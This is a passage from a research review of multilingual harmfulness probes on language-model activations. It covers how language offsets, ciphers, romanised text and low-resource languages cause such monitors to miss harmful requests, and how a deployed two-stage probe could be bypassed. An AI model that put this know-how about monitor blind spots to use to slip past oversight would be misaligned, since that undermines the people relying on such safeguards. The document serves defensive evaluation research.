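| Llama-3.1-8B | last of prompt | 0.898 (12) | 0.953 (14) | 0.932 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | last of answer | 0.924 (19) | 0.963 (15) | 0.949 |
| Mistral-7B | last of prompt | 0.917 (14) | 0.939 (2) | 0.893 |
| Mistral-7B | last of answer | 0.939 (15) | 0.991 (19) | 0.977 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | last of prompt | 0.876 (15) | 0.943 (14) | 0.962 |
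| Qwen2.5-7B | last of answer | 0.934 (27) | 0.964 (16) | 0.981 |

The English-trained probes had AUROCs of 0.876 to 0.939 on Hinglish, and the Hindi-trained ones did better in all six comparisons. Compared with the Hinglish-trained probes, the English-trained ones were 0.034 lower on average and the Hindi-trained ones 0.010 higher. (Singh's text gives averages of 0.043 and 0.017, which don't match the individual results.)

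Singh suggests that Hindi-trained probes did better because the mixtures kept Hindi grammar and most of the Hindi words. That fits the results on anchoring, but the probes may have scored higher simply because the Hinglish questions are edited copies of the Hindi questions used to train them. Holding out a set of passages in every language would remove this advantage.

All six English-trained probes did better on Hinglish than on held-out English. In Llama, for example, the AUROC at the last prompt token was 0.769 in English and 0.898 in Hinglish. Code-switching is unlikely to make the truthfulness signal clearer, so something else probably made the two classes easier to separate in Hinglish.

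The labels may be responsible. Singh counted an answer as faithful if enough of its words matched a reference answer. By this measure, Qwen was faithful on 81.5% of the English questions but only 3.3% of the Hindi ones and 5.9% of the Hinglish ones, even though the passage contains the answer. A correct English reply to a Hindi question would share no words with a Hindi reference, so it would count as hallucinated. The probes may therefore partly predict which language the model will answer in.

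The low rates also make some of the AUROCs imprecise. Mistral answered under 1% of the Hinglish questions faithfully, or at most 22. If scores are normally distributed, an AUROC of 0.94 based on about 20 faithful answers has a standard error of roughly 0.024, which is about as large as many of the differences in the table. Llama's results are more precise because about 24% of its Hinglish answers were faithful.

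Singh's results are mildly encouraging for harmfulness probes in Hinglish, but they don't show whether a threshold set on English would still work. They are also weak evidence about mixtures with a low-resource language, because Hindi is a comparatively easy case. Balani and Panda's English probe did far better in Hindi than in Amharic.

### Romanised text

Singh's mixtures also differ from most real Hinglish because the Hindi words apparently stay in Devanagari, their usual script. The survey *Scripts Through Time* (2026) reports that language models encode concepts "identically" in native and romanised script. If this held for whole activations, a probe would give both versions of a request the same score.

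Part of the background to this claim is *RomanLens* (2025), which used the logit lens to find romanised forms of the next word in a model's last six or seven layers, before the model writes it in the native script. This didn't happen with Chinese. *The Latin Substrate* (2026) extends the finding to converting text from one script to another. But a harmfulness probe reads the representation of a request, usually in earlier layers, so romanised forms of upcoming words are weak evidence about whether it will work on romanised input.

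Park and colleagues tested romanised input directly, using 49 mixed Hindi–English questions in Aya-Expanse-8B. For mixtures with Hindi grammar, romanising the Hindi words changed the anchor bias from −1.02 to −3.03, so these questions moved further towards the Hindi side even though they were now entirely in Latin letters. Mixtures with English grammar moved the other way, from +0.07 to +0.71. The activations therefore differ between the two scripts. The concepts could still be the same if script only adds an offset. A probe might then rank romanised requests correctly but need a different threshold.

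Tokenisation could be the reason for the difference. *IndicJR* (2026), a benchmark of jailbreaks in 12 South Asian languages, attributes the effects of spelling to tokenisation rather than to script. But it uses standardised transliteration, whereas users spell the same word in several ways. To test a harmfulness probe properly, researchers would need both harmful and harmless romanised requests that the same people had typed themselves.

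### A probe can read only what the model has decoded

Ciphers make it easier than natural languages do to distinguish the effects of the probe's training from those of the model's understanding. Verma and colleagues trained their OmniGuard classifier on half of a set of 73 languages and ciphers, including eight ciphers, and report an average accuracy of 73.06% on all 20 ciphers. Of the 12 ciphers left out of training, eight aren't entirely new to the classifier, because they are alphabet shifts like some of those it was trained on. The underlying model, Llama-3.3-70B, had no special training on ciphers, and its low U-Scores on them suggest that it mostly couldn't read them.

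OmniGuard's 73.06% accuracy on ciphers appears to be an average over seven test sets. The other results imply that five of these contain only harmful prompts and two are about half harmless. Flagging every prompt would then score about (5 × 100 + 2 × 50) / 7 = 86%, which is higher than OmniGuard's score. One of the comparison classifiers flags almost nothing and scores 14%, which fits this calculation. OmniGuard's accuracy therefore doesn't show that it can tell encoded harmful prompts from encoded harmless ones. An AUROC for each cipher would show how well it separates them.

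He, Sel and colleagues (2026), in *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs*, changed the model instead of the probe. They trained a linear probe on Llama-3.1-8B to detect harmful conversations about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The probe averages scores over windows of 16 tokens and combines the eight highest-scoring windows, rather than using only the last token. On plain text, it reached an AUROC of 99.90%.

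They then applied the probe to text in five character ciphers. With the original model, the probe's AUROC was only about 60%. After they fine-tuned the model on the ciphers by training a small add-on to its weights, the same probe reached an AUROC of up to 98.85% without retraining.

The contrast with OmniGuard suggests that a probe doesn't need encoded training examples if the model can decode the text. Once the model had learned the ciphers, its activations for harmful encoded text evidently resembled those for harmful plain text closely enough for the old probe to work. The two headline figures can't be compared directly, because one is an accuracy and the other an AUROC, and the models and kinds of harm also differ. The rise from 60% to 98.85% is stronger evidence, because the probe stayed the same and only the model changed.

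*Towards Safeguarding LLM Fine-tuning APIs against Cipher Attacks* (2025) further supports this with a simpler probe that reads only the last token. In models fine-tuned on ciphers, such probes accurately predicted harmful behaviour for ciphers and cipher families absent from the probes' training data. Neither study tested attackers who adapt to the probe, for example by training the model to hide the relevant activations.

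A probe may fail even when the model can decode the text. In another experiment, Verma and colleagues trained OmniGuard only on English and tested it on prompts embedded in Python code as a list, a stack or a string. Llama-3.3-70B can presumably read such code, but accuracy was close to 50%, which is chance on this balanced test. Accuracy rose to nearly 100% with fewer than five examples of the new format, so the model's activations contained usable information that the English-trained classifier had missed. However, the harmful prompts came from AdvBench and the harmless ones from a collection of online comments, so the few examples may have taught the classifier to tell the two sources apart rather than to recognise harm.

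A low-resource language might resemble a cipher that the model has only partly learned. The AUROC of about 60% on unfamiliar ciphers is close to that of Balani and Panda's English probe on Amharic hard negatives, although the model's poor understanding of Amharic is only one possible explanation. If that explanation is right, teaching the model more Amharic could improve an English probe without any Amharic harm labels.

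Partial understanding is also the more dangerous case. If a model can't decode a request, it can't give a useful answer, so a missed detection does little harm. A model that understands just enough to help might represent the harm too weakly for the probe to detect. He et al. report results only before and after fine-tuning. They could test for this by saving several checkpoints during fine-tuning and measuring how well each one answers encoded questions and how many harmful encoded requests the probe catches at a fixed threshold.

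## What multilingual data changes in the probe and in the model

A developer whose English-trained probe works badly in Telugu can add Telugu data to the probe's training set or to the model's. Adding labelled Telugu prompts to the probe's training set changes the probe's weights and threshold but not the model's activations. This can correct a shifted threshold or a wrong direction, but it can't supply a harm signal that the activations lack. Training the model on more Telugu changes the activations, so it could strengthen the signal and help even a probe trained without Telugu prompts. But it costs far more, and its effect is harder to measure because two models rarely differ only in their training languages.

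### What a second language teaches a probe

In an English training set, every activation has the same language offset, so training doesn't penalise a probe whose scores would change with a different offset. If the training set has harmful and harmless prompts in two languages, a shift in scores between the languages makes them worse at predicting the labels, so fitting moves the probe away from directions in which the languages differ.

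In the two-dimensional example, the activations of harmless English prompts average (0, 1) and those of harmful ones average (3, 5). Suppose a second language shifts every activation by (−4, 0). The English probe, which points along (0.6, 0.8), then scores every prompt 2.4 lower. The average score of harmful prompts falls from 5.8 to 3.4, just above the threshold of 3.3, so the probe misses nearly half of the harmful prompts in that language.

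A probe that used only the second coordinate would avoid this problem. Harmless prompts would average 1 and harmful ones 5 in both languages, so a threshold of 3 would work for both. But the probe would ignore the harm signal in the first coordinate, so with the same noise as before (a standard deviation of 2.5), its AUROC in English would be 0.87 instead of 0.92. Fitting on both languages gives a direction between this one and the English-trained probe's.

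A third language benefits only if its offset resembles the differences covered in training. Testing whether multilingual training produces a probe that works in new languages therefore requires languages left out of training.

### OmniGuard and its held-out languages

Verma and colleagues built OmniGuard for this purpose. The conference version of the paper is *MULTIGUARD* (Verma, Hines and colleagues, 2025). OmniGuard averages Llama-3.3-70B's activations over all tokens in a prompt, at the layer with the best U-Score, and feeds the average into a small neural network with hidden layers of 512 and 256 units. Because the network is nonlinear, it could in principle learn a different boundary for each language.

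Verma and colleagues started with 2,800 English examples, half of them harmful. They translated these with Google Translate and encoded them in ciphers, then trained on 29 natural languages and eight ciphers. That makes about 103,000 training examples, all versions of the same 2,800 texts. They held out 24 natural languages, including Amharic, Zulu and Lao, and 12 ciphers.

OmniGuard's accuracy averaged 86.22% across all 53 natural languages, 88.25% in high-resource languages and 85.56% in low-resource ones. On seven test sets translated from English, it averaged 81.88% in the languages and ciphers held out of training. The average across all 73 languages and ciphers was 84.85%, so the 37 used in training must have averaged about 87.7%. The drop of about six points is small, and ciphers probably account for some of it, since they make up a larger share of the held-out group than of the training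 group.

Most of the test sets contain only harmful prompts, so flagging every prompt would score well, as it would with the ciphers. The comparison classifier that flags almost nothing scores below 1% on nine of the 13 sets and between 39% and 50% on the other four, so only those four seem to include harmless text.

The table compares OmniGuard with the trivial strategy of flagging everything and with PolyGuard, a text classifier trained on 1.91 million examples in 17 languages. PolyGuard's average on the four mixed sets and the figures for flagging everything are calculated from the published results.

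| Test sets | Flagging everything | OmniGuard | PolyGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six multilingual sets | 85% | 86.4% | 83.2% |
| Seven translated sets, all languages and ciphers | 86% | 84.9% | 66.1% |
| The same seven, held-out languages and ciphers | 86% | 81.9% | 75.1% (after fine-tuning) |
| The four sets that include harmless text | 53% | 73.4% | 75.4% |

OmniGuard's overall accuracy is about what flagging everything would achieve. The last row shows that it can tell harmful from harmless text to some extent, but PolyGuard does slightly better there. OmniGuard's lead over PolyGuard therefore comes from the test sets that don't measure false alarms. The four mixed sets also don't show how many ordinary chatbot requests OmniGuard would flag, because they contain toxic comments and tweets instead of requests.

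Verma and colleagues also compared OmniGuard's accuracy in each language with how well Llama classified the sentiment of film reviews in that language. Languages with higher accuracy on one task generally had higher accuracy on the other, which fits the idea that a probe depends on the model's understanding. In some languages, however, harm detection was fairly accurate even though sentiment classification was near chance. Because so many of the test sets contain only harmful examples, a classifier that flagged most text the model couldn't interpret would produce the same result.

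OmniGuard's results also don't show how much the translations helped, because Verma and colleagues didn't report an English-only version on the natural languages. To measure this, they could train the same network on only the 2,800 English examples and compare its AUROC with OmniGuard's in the 24 held-out languages. Datta and colleagues found that multilingual training greatly improved the hallucination detectors they tested, but all the test languages were in the training set.

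### A linear classifier built from ten harm directions

Aziz and colleagues built a simpler multilingual classifier, trained on their ten high-resource languages and then adjusted with a few examples from a low-resource one. They first computed a separate harm direction for each of the ten languages. They then stacked these directions as the rows of a matrix and took its singular vectors, which are perpendicular axes ordered by how much of the directions' combined squared length each accounts for. If there were only two directions, of equal length and with a cosine of 0.8 between them, the first axis would lie halfway between them and account for 90% of that total. The second would account for the remaining 10%, which is the difference between the two languages.

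The classifier projects an activation h onto r of these axes, the columns of a matrix B, and fits a logistic regression to the resulting coordinates:

z = Bᵀh, g = w · z + c

The classifier flags a prompt if g is above a threshold. Since w · Bᵀh equals (Bw) · h, this is still a linear probe on the original activation, but its direction must be a combination of the ten languages' harm directions. With r = 10, it fits ten weights in Qwen instead of 3,584, so it is much less likely to overfit. However, it can't use any part of a language's harm signal that lies outside the span of those ten directions.

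Using ten axes instead of one raised the average F1 in the low-resource languages from 0.866 to 0.895 in Gemma, from 0.781 to 0.815 in Qwen and from 0.680 to 0.720 in Llama. Aziz and colleagues appear to have chosen ten by comparing test scores, so the gain may be slightly overstated.

They also retrained OmniGuard on the same ten languages and fine-tuned it with the same few target-language examples. The linear classifiers did about as well or better, most clearly in Qwen. OmniGuard's extra flexibility didn't obviously help, though it also differed from the linear classifiers in using another layer and averaging over tokens.

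### Tests on prompts from other sources

To see whether the classifiers depended on PolyRefuse's particular harmful prompts, Aziz and colleagues tested them on MultiJail and IndoSafety. IndoSafety covers formal and colloquial Indonesian, Javanese, Sundanese and Minangkabau. Native speakers wrote or edited its prompts, and some concern local risks such as regional separatism and religious tensions.

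The scores below are balanced accuracy, the average of the share of harmful prompts flagged and the share of harmless prompts left unflagged. Guessing or flagging everything scores 0.5. Gemma's best classifier reached 0.933 on MultiJail and 0.902 on IndoSafety, and Qwen's reached 0.893 on IndoSafety. In both models, the best classifier used the single pooled direction, with a threshold set on one harmful and one harmless example, and did better than the ten-direction classifier. In Llama, the ten-direction classifier did better than the single direction, but reached only 0.765 and 0.713 on the two datasets.

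Neither IndoSafety nor MultiJail has matching harmless prompts, so both tests used machine-translated ones from PolyRefuse. Those prompts are Alpaca instructions, so a classifier could score well just by recognising them.

The kinds of harm missed also suggest that the classifiers rely partly on alarming words. On IndoSafety, most of the drop came from prompts about private information, misleading claims and overreliance on chatbots. These prompts are worded less directly than a request for a weapon.

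False alarms could be a serious problem in Llama. In a separate experiment, Llama's classifier missed only 5.5% of IndoSafety's harmful prompts. If that classifier also had the balanced accuracy of 0.713, it would flag about 52% of harmless prompts, since (0.945 + 0.481) / 2 = 0.713. This estimate is rough because the two figures may come from different thresholds, but the 5.5% miss rate alone doesn't show how well the classifier separates harmful prompts from harmless ones.

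### Whether one language's examples help another

A developer may have labelled examples in Swahili but none in Burmese. Aziz and colleagues therefore added examples from one low-resource language to the high-resource training data and tested the classifier on the other five. They also steered the model by adding the harm direction to its activations when the classifier flagged a prompt, to encourage a refusal, and removing the direction otherwise. They measured the result by refusal selectivity, the percentage of harmful prompts refused minus the percentage of harmless prompts refused.

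| | Gemma | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| F1 with examples from the same language | 0.912 | 0.843 | 0.804 |
| F1 with examples from another low-resource language | 0.908 | 0.792 | 0.628 |
| Selectivity of the untouched model | 60.1 | 15.3 | 26.6 |
| Selectivity with high-resource data only | 75.6 | 38.6 | 19.0 |
| Selectivity with 32 target-language examples per class | 79.6 | 42.4 | 41.5 |

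In Gemma, the choice of low-resource language for the examples makes little difference. In Llama, the average F1 with examples from another language is below 0.70, the score from flagging every prompt. Neither a shared script nor a shared language family predicts which pairs work. Six languages is a small sample for finding such a pattern, but for now a developer has little basis for guessing that Swahili examples, for instance, will work for Yoruba.

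Llama's result is probably due to its low-resource languages needing different thresholds. The 64 target-language examples among 4,000 high-resource prompts can't have changed the logistic regression much. They matter mainly because the threshold depends on them.

A bad threshold is especially dangerous with the steering method. If a harmful Khmer prompt scores below a threshold set on high-resource languages, the method removes the harm direction, and the model becomes less likely to refuse than it would be without steering. Llama's refusal rate on harmful Khmer prompts fell from 44.8% to 25.3% in this way. With 32 Khmer examples per class, it rose to 58.2%, while the refusal rate on harmless prompts stayed at about 5%. A monitor that only blocks the prompts it flags doesn't carry this risk, because the model's own safeguards still apply to any prompt the monitor misses.

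The extra examples improved selectivity in 17 of the 18 combinations of model and language, but sometimes also increased refusal of harmless prompts. In Qwen, they raised refusal of harmful Sinhala prompts from 61.2% to 74.7% and refusal of harmless ones from 16.8% to 25.6%. PolyRefuse's harmless prompts are clearly harmless, so requests that only sound dangerous would probably be refused even more often.

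### Failures of detection and failures of refusal

Each model received 3,432 harmful prompts in the six low-resource languages. Even with 32 target-language examples per class, many of these prompts didn't lead to a refusal, either because the classifier missed them or because it flagged them but adding the harm direction wasn't enough to make the model refuse.

| Model | Harmful prompts not refused | Missed by the classifier | Flagged but still not refused |
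|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | 315 | 295 (93.7%) | 20 (6.3%) |
| Llama | 1,786 | 888 (49.7%) | 898 (50.3%) |
| Qwen | 1,281 | 412 (32.2%) | 869 (67.8%) |

Gemma has the fewest missed prompts, although readers could infer from the percentages that detection works worst there. Detection errors dominate in Gemma only because it refuses almost every prompt that the classifier flags.

The last column wouldn't count as failure for a monitor that blocks the requests it flags. In Amharic, Qwen's classifier flagged 83.6% of harmful prompts, but 52.1% of all harmful Amharic prompts were flagged and still not refused. A monitor could have blocked those without relying on Qwen to refuse. In Burmese, 89% of Qwen's remaining failures were detection errors, which blocking flagged prompts wouldn't fix, so the remedy depends on the language even within one model.

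Training the probe on more target-language data would help only with the missed prompts, and it wouldn't help with those if their harmfulness barely changes the model's activations.

### Aya-Expanse and Qwen

He and colleagues' cipher experiment showed that training a model can make a failing probe work without changing the probe. No one has run the equivalent experiment for a natural language, so the nearest evidence comes from comparing models trained on different languages.

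Balani and Panda ran the same hard-negative test on Qwen2.5-7B and Aya-Expanse-8B. *Hearing to Translate* (2025), a study of speech translation, describes the larger Aya-Expanse-32B as optimised for 23 high- and mid-resource languages. Balani and Panda classify Telugu, Swahili and Amharic as low-resource, so these are unlikely to be among the 23. If multilingual training strengthens harm representations mainly in the languages it covers, Aya should do better than Qwen in languages such as Hindi, but not in the three low-resource ones.

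That is roughly what happened. The AUROC drop from easy to hard negatives in Hindi was 0.069 in Qwen but only 0.019 in Aya, while the average low-resource drop was 0.276 in Qwen and 0.251 in Aya. Even the small low-resource improvement is misleading. Aya's drop is smaller only because its easy-negative scores start lower, especially in Amharic. The hard-negative scores themselves show no improvement:

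| Language | AUROC in Aya minus AUROC in Qwen, hard negatives |
|---|---|
| French | +0.002 |
| Spanish | +0.002 |
| Mandarin | +0.010 |
| Vietnamese | +0.009 |
| Arabic | +0.004 |
| Hindi | +0.049 |
| Telugu | +0.013 |
| Swahili | −0.019 |
| Amharic | −0.014 |

With 200 harmful and 250 harmless prompts, the Hindi difference has a standard error of roughly 0.015, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. The other differences are too small to be meaningful. Only the Hindi result is therefore evidence that Aya's training helps, partly because Qwen already did so well in most of the other languages that there was little room for improvement.

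Aya and Qwen also differ in too many ways to isolate the cause. Aya's tokenizer splits Hindi into fewer tokens than Qwen's and Amharic into more, which alone could produce the same pattern. The hard-negative probe reads a later layer in Qwen than in Aya, which could have hurt the Hindi score there. Aya's developers trained it on people's preferences in several languages, so the benefit could come from safety-related examples in Hindi rather than more Hindi text.

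Ifebi and colleagues found a similar limit to Aya's training. In Aya, Qwen and a third model, harmful and harmless prompts stayed well separated in the two best-resourced of four language tiers, but separation declined from the third tier onward. Separation in Swahili was well below the rest of its tier in all three models. Multilingual training doesn't seem to help the languages it leaves out very much, at least in these models.

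A better experiment would take two copies of the same model, then train one further on Telugu text and the other on the same amount of English text, without changing the tokenizer or architecture. Because further training can change the English activations too, researchers would fit a separate English probe to each copy, then compare the two probes on Telugu hard negatives. A third copy trained on Telugu refusals would separate the effect of knowing the language from the effect of safety training in it.

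### Multilingual safety training

Several groups train models to refuse harmful requests in more languages, but they mostly evaluate the models' replies. No published work appears to compare an English-trained probe's AUROC in other languages before and after such training.

*MPO* (2025) comes closest. It trains a model to prefer safe replies over unsafe ones as strongly in other languages as it does in its dominant language. Plots of Llama-3.1-8B's activations show safe and unsafe inputs further apart in Chinese, Arabic and Swahili after training. This is encouraging, especially for Swahili, but the plots show the final layer, where activations largely reflect the next word. The inputs also include replies, and a refusal looks different from a helpful answer whether or not the model represents the request as harmful. The plots have no separation score, so one can't tell how much a probe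 would gain.

*Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* (2026) removes refusal from models before training them to refuse again in different combinations of 12 European languages, so any refusal that appears afterwards comes from the new training. It evaluates the models on safety and general ability. *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026) cites this work for the finding that refusal training in English alone transfers unevenly to other languages. Recording the activations of the English-only and multilingual versions on the same prompts would show whether their representations of harm differ as much as their refusals do. The languages are all European, though, so the result wouldn't settle what happens in Amharic or Telugu.

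*How I Aligned Your Model* provides safety training data in 60 languages, with harmful and benign requests built from the same templates. These pairs are meant for training models, but they are also close to what multilingual probes lack, because the harmless requests share the harmful ones' wording. Developers would need to keep some templates out of both the model's and the probe's training, or the probe might learn which phrase in each template marks the harmful version.

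Aziz and colleagues also cite two methods, by Bu and colleagues (2026) and Yang and colleagues (2026), that train models to represent text more consistently across languages. These methods target the activations more directly than training on replies does, and models trained with them would be particularly worth probing. But greater consistency in overall meaning wouldn't guarantee a shared harm direction, for the same reason that a high U-Score doesn't.

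Any such test should include a probe on the last token of the request. Safety training in Swahili also makes the model refuse more often in Swahili, and a probe on the last format token might detect refusal instead of harm.

### What developers report about deployed probes

Cunningham and colleagues describe the training and testing of Anthropic's deployed probe in some detail, but report no results by language. The probe's training data is synthetic and follows an earlier Anthropic method, so it may well include translations, and we don't know whether the probe was trained only on English.

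The system's overall results don't show how well it works in a particular language. In a month of real traffic, it flagged 0.05% of requests. Suppose 0.1% of requests are in Amharic and the system wrongly flags 10% of those. That would raise the overall rate by 0.01 percentage points, which would be easy to miss without separate figures for each language. Missed attacks are even harder to see because they don't add to the flag rate.

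Paid attackers also spent about 1,736 hours trying to defeat the system. They found one serious vulnerability, but no method that extracted detailed answers to all eight target questions. Presumably they could write in any language, so this is some indirect evidence that switching languages isn't an easy way to defeat the system. But Cunningham and colleagues don't say which languages the attackers tried, and a skilled attacker who speaks only English might never test a language that Claude handles badly.

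The probe's errors in a language would affect both stages of the system. The probe passes about 5.5% of exchanges to the heavier text classifier, and the final score for those exchanges is 0.55 times the probe's score plus 0.45 times the classifier's. If a language offset lowered the probe's score by 2, some harmful exchanges would never reach the classifier, and those that did would have a final score 1.1 lower. The classifier might compensate if it handled the language better, but only for exchanges the probe passed on.

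Checking for such a shift would take fairly little work. Anthropic could translate a sample of its harmful and harmless test exchanges, have speakers of each language check the translations, and report the share that passes the first stage in each language at the current threshold.
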